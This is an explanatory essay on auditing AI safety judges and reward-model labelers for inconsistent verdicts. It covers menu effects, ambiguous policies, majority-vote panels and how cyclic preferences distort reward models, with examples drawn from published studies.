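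A moderation policy could contain a similar norm, such as never using the harshest available action except against threats. Suppose a post insults a coworker, and the judge can either hide it or remove it. Removal is the harshest option, so the judge hides the post. If the auditor adds suspension, which is harsher, the norm permits removal, and the judge may choose it. Switching from hiding to removal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the judge followed the same sensible policy both times.

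Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008) responds to Sen with a test that allows for such norms. The norm first rules out some options on each menu, and a single ranking must then explain the choices among the rest.

A judge can still fail this version. The norm against the harshest action could explain why GPT-4o-mini removed some posts in PrefGraph's benchmark only when suspension was also on the menu. It can't explain why the model switched from removal to suspension when approval was added, because suspension is the harshest action on both menus.

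The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mentions another reply, that conditions on menus apply only when changing the menu gives the chooser no new information about the options. It also questions whether anyone can identify such changes without relying on similar conditions. An auditor can at least check whether the reversals disappear when every prompt mentions all five actions. If they do, that would suggest the judge was treating the menu as information about the post.

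Sen's argument weakens an audit of a safety judge less than it weakens a study of shoppers, because a safety judge usually has a written policy that states its aim. But the argument still means the auditor has to interpret that policy before calling any set of choices inconsistent.

### How much a finer description can excuse

The guest's cycle also disappears if we count taking the small apple out of politeness and taking it when the alternative is an orange as different options. In John Broome's example of where such redescription leads, as Mamou presents it, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He explains that staying home would look cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. This splits staying home into two options, and the resulting four options fit into one ranking. But someone with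 no such reason could draw the same distinction and escape any charge of inconsistency.

Broome suggests two remedies. We could treat options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between the options unless the distinction gives them a reason to care. Both remedies imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which many philosophers reject. They think a person may prefer anything, as long as the preferences are consistent with each other.

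An auditor can accept Broome's remedies more easily, because a safety judge is supposed to apply a policy, not its own preferences. If the policy makes the dose relevant and the user's name irrelevant, a difference in names can't justify contradictory verdicts. The consistency axioms can't determine which differences are relevant. Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the chooser, and doesn't address whether that description is legitimate.

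James Dreier proposed a more permissive test, in which Maurice is rational if he really cares about how staying home compares with the particular alternative. We could check this by asking whether he would rather have "home, when the alternative was Rome" than mountaineering. Mamou replies that some people with reasonable cycles would fail this check, and others could pass it for an unrelated reason. Asking an AI judge is also problematic because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any verdict after the fact.

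The auditor should therefore count only differences justified in advance, and separately test any noticed later. In the opening example, changing the user to a nurse may also have changed who will take the drug, since nurses usually ask on behalf of patients. To test this, the auditor can write one version where the ordinary adult asks on behalf of an elderly relative and another where the nurse asks about their own headache. If the judge flags both answers meant for someone else and passes both meant for the user, the missing factor was who would take the drug.

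A missing factor may also explain some published results. In their study of safety criteria and harm categories, Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten variants of each answer in the regulated-advice group and treated them all as equivalent in meaning. But one variant was more assertive than the original, and another was more cautious, with words such as "appears" and "may". A judge could reasonably consider cautious advice safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety labels for these variants matched 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Its alpha for whether an answer contained warnings was 0.39, compared with 0.83 across translations. Separating the variants that changed only formality from those that changed confidence would help show how much of the disagreement was real inconsistency.

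### When the written policy has several readings

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found one judge switching between readings of a vague criterion. They had each judge assess refusal, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity as well as safety. In a sample of English and Hindi verdicts, Gemini sometimes treated cultural sensitivity as the presence of cultural cues and sometimes as a matter of discrimination or stereotyping. Across six languages, its alpha for this criterion was below 0.2 for both regulated advice and violence, compared with about 0.8 for whether the answer gave an explanation. Part of this gap may be legitimate, since translating an answer can change how well it suits its audience.

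Different judges also agreed much more on concrete criteria. For violence and other overt harms, agreement among the six judges (alpha) was 0.89 to 0.93 on whether the chatbot had refused, but −0.04 to 0.03 on cultural sensitivity.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer policy, OpenAI's model spec, which describes how its models should behave. They gave the full document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

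Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, with an average of 72%. If the judges had flagged responses at random at the same average rate, they would have agreed 52% of the time. The actual average is 42% of the way from 52% to perfect agreement, which gives a Fleiss' kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement among three or more judges) of 0.42.

Differences in strictness don't explain all of the disagreement between Sonnet and o3. Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses and o3 flagged 35.5%. If strictness were the only difference, Sonnet would have flagged everything o3 flagged, and the two would have agreed on 87% of responses. They agreed on only 68%, so o3 flagged and Sonnet passed about 10% of all responses.

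In one example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 judged that the response complied with the spec because it contained nothing false. Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to differing interpretations like these, not to a judge overlooking something.

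They also found cases where the spec's principles conflict. Answering a risky question may violate a safety restriction, while refusing may violate the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. A judge applying both principles literally would flag either response, so the contradiction comes from the policy.

The kappa of 0.42 is probably lower than it would be on ordinary traffic, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their scenarios to force trade-offs between values. It also doesn't show that any judge alternated between readings, because kappa measures agreement between judges, and each could have applied its own reading coherently.

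### Whether clearer rules cure the problem

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce ambiguity with methods borrowed from law. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that a response must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%.

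The researchers first told the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction, but only a few instructions reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

They then had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement. This time a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each rule under all 12 interpretive instructions, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If each judgment is a yes or no, entropy is 0 when all 12 agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. On conversations the rewriting model had not seen, average entropy ranged from 0.265 to 0.413 for the original rules and from 0.016 to 0.096 for the best rewrites.

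If a clearer rule removes a contradiction, the original rule probably caused it. But a rewrite can also produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while its rewrite only forbade promoting or condoning them. A reply about fixing a printer might fail the original rule on a literal reading because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the rewrite. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, judges will easily agree on a rule that nearly every ordinary reply satisfies, so the auditor should include cases that ought to violate it.

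In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to treating all such disagreement as a defect. Reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, and judges that all give the same answer can create a false impression of consensus. This is a good reason to let people choose and defend a reading openly instead of leaving the choice to a rewriting model, but it doesn't justify a single judge using different readings for different users.

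The auditor can test for ambiguity by writing out each plausible reading of the policy and using each version as the judge's policy. The medicine judge's policy covers answers that "could lead" someone to take or give a harmful dose, which might include readers who ignore warnings or only those who follow them. For the over-limit answer that includes a warning, the judge should flag it for both the adult and the nurse under the stricter reading, and pass it for both under the more lenient one. If it does, the ambiguity explains the original contradiction. If it treats the two users differently under both versions, this ambiguity is not the cause.

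### Several policies and incomplete priorities

Some AI labelers use several policies by design. In Constitutional AI, as He and colleagues describe it, the labeler compares each pair of responses under a principle drawn at random. It might prefer A to B for honesty, B to C for harmlessness, and C to A for privacy. These labels form a cycle even if the labeler applies every principle perfectly. If the developer records which principle produced each label, the auditor can test the labels from each principle separately.

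The auditor may suspect that other judges apply a different policy depending on the language or the user's tone. Splitting the verdicts by language makes any test easier to pass, because each group has fewer verdicts that could contradict each other. The auditor should compare the result with those from random splits into groups of the same sizes.

If nothing visible triggers the change, pairwise choices may not reveal it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences cannot identify the mix of preferences among labelers, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose a judge ranks responses A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. Its choices on each pair split evenly, as they would if it chose at random. If the auditor asks for complete rankings, this judge will give only two of the six possible orders, while a judge that ranks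 at random will eventually give all six. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to models' choices suggest that this possibility is worth testing.

A judge may also have a single policy that leaves some questions open. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how they apply to a particular case. When principles conflict or none settles the case, the label depends on some further judgment, perhaps made through a tie-breaking rule or the labelers' instructions. Suppose the medicine judge's policy requires answers to be useful and cautious but gives neither priority. The judge may then have no ranking between a detailed answer and a referral to a pharmacist. If it has to choose anyway, that choice may form a cycle with its other choices.

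The auditor can distinguish missing priorities from indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose the judge picks the detailed answer over the referral half the time, and the auditor adds a useful sentence to the detailed answer. If the judge valued the two answers equally, it should now pick the improved version more than half the time. If the improved version reliably beats the original detailed answer but still beats the referral only half the time, the judge probably has no settled ranking between the detailed answer and the referral. The developer can then add a priority to the written policy and repeat the test.

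### When no explanation works

If some contradictions survive all of these tests, the auditor can conclude only that none of the policies tested predicts the judge's verdicts on new cases. This doesn't prove that no policy exists, because a lookup table fits any set of stable verdicts.

For example, the auditor might write 20 paraphrases of the nurse's question and find that the judge flags the answer for 11 of them and passes it for 9. Each verdict stays the same on reruns. The auditor looks for a pattern in length, tone and formality, then uses it to predict the verdicts on another 20 paraphrases. If the predictions do no better than always guessing the more common verdict, this is good evidence that incidental differences in phrasing determine the verdict. The developer may then need to send such cases to a person or use another judge, since clarifying the policy won't address the cause.

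### Coherence is not correctness

A judge that passes every answer is coherent, because it never treats a worse case more leniently or changes its verdict when someone rewords the policy. It behaves as if missing a harmful answer hardly mattered. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, it will be 95% accurate but miss all 50. A judge that caught 45 of the 50, raised 20 false alarms and contradicted itself a few times would clearly be more useful as a safety filter.

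Failing the factor test puts an upper limit on the judge's accuracy. If the auditor has the directions of the factors right, at least one verdict in every contradictory pair must be wrong, so 12 such pairs with no verdict in common mean at least 12 errors. If those pairs come from a set of 100 verdicts, the judge's accuracy on that set is at most 88%. The auditor can establish this without having any correct labels. Passing the test does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

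Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it much more accurate. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on general-purpose judges by removing cyclic preferences from their training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare the answers 14 models gave to AlpacaEval questions. They found groups of answers connected by cycles, ordered the answers in each group by number of wins, and discarded the preferences that contradicted this order, which were about 20% of the data. They then trained some Qwen2.5-7B judges on the original preferences and others on the filtered ones.

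Filtering reduced the average share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5% across the training sets. These figures are much higher than the usual rates for triples, partly because one long cycle can include many answers and ties can complete a cycle. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement depended on which preferences the filter removed.

Agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. On one of the five training sets, filtering reduced the share of answers in cycles by 15.6 percentage points, while human agreement stayed at 66.9%. The filter can make a judge's preferences more consistent, but it also preserves systematic errors. If the labeler consistently favors long answers, those answers win more comparisons, and the filtered data will favor them too.

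### When a panel contradicts itself

Developers sometimes combine several judges by majority vote. The majority verdicts can contradict each other even if every judge is coherent. This is called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a policy makes an answer unsafe only if it has both a dose over the limit and an inadequate warning.

| Judge | Dose over the limit? | Warning inadequate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
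| First | yes | yes | unsafe |
| Second | yes | no | safe |
| Third | no | yes | safe |
| Majority | yes | yes | safe |

Each judge applies the policy correctly to its own findings. But a majority finds that the dose is over the limit, a majority finds that the warning is inadequate, and a majority still votes "safe." If the panel publishes all three results, it will be reporting a verdict of "safe" alongside findings that require a verdict of "unsafe" under the policy.

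The developer has to decide what the panel votes on. If the panel votes only on the verdict, this answer passes, and the developer should publish each judge's reasons separately. If the panel votes on each condition and a program applies the policy, the answer fails even though two of the three judges would have passed it. Voting on conditions makes the public explanation more consistent, but every judge has to answer more questions.

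When a panel compares responses, its majority preferences can also form a cycle. This happens if three judges hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A single judge that draws among those rankings at random produces the same cycle in its majority preferences. An auditor who tests only the panel's preferences can't distinguish the panel from a single judge with cyclic preferences, so the individual votes are worth keeping.

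Majority verdicts of safe or unsafe are more robust on the factor test. If every judge follows the stated directions, making a case more dangerous never changes a vote from unsafe to safe. The number of unsafe votes therefore can't fall, so the majority verdict can't change from unsafe to safe either. This holds only if the same judges vote on every case.

The voting rule can matter more than any of these contradictions. Zhang and colleagues found that a majority of their judges flagged all five OpenAI models' responses in 9.7% of the scenarios where those models differed most. When one judge's objection was enough to flag a response, the figure was 49.4%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest using how often each pair of judges agrees to help choose a panel's members. That should reduce conflicts, but judges that agree may share the same mistakes.

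### What incoherent labels do to a reward model

*Back to Blackwell* (2026) concludes that the standard way of training a reward model, which fits one ordering to the responses, is unsuited to cyclic feedback from AI judges. A cycle among A, B and C produces equal scores only if the developer compares every pair equally often, which is rare. Suppose the data contain three labels for A over B, one for B over C, and one for C over A. The standard formula then ranks A first, C second and B third. It gives A a 65% chance of beating C, although the labeler preferred C in their only comparison. If the developer had collected three labels for B over C and one for each of the other pairs, B would have ranked first. The labeler's preferences are the same in both datasets, but the chatbot would learn to favor different responses.

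*Back to Blackwell* describes methods that work without a single ranking. They look for a way of responding that the judge prefers as often as possible, even against the strongest alternative. For a simple cycle among A, B and C, they give each response a third of the time, so that no alternative wins more than half its comparisons. This mix may be reasonable if the cycle reflects several legitimate priorities. If the cycle comes from position bias or an ambiguous rule, the developer should fix the cause and collect new labels.

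Random errors do less damage than the word "incoherent" suggests. If the developer compares every pair equally often and each label has a 10% chance of being reversed, an 80% preference becomes 74%. The gaps between scores shrink, but with enough data their order stays the same. Systematic errors don't average out. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that treating a biased judge's preferences as human ones can move the fitted reward away from what people want. The damage depends on how the judge's errors line up with the features the reward model uses, and on which comparisons the developer collects. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will never produce a cycle, but a chatbot trained on its labels will learn to write longer answers.
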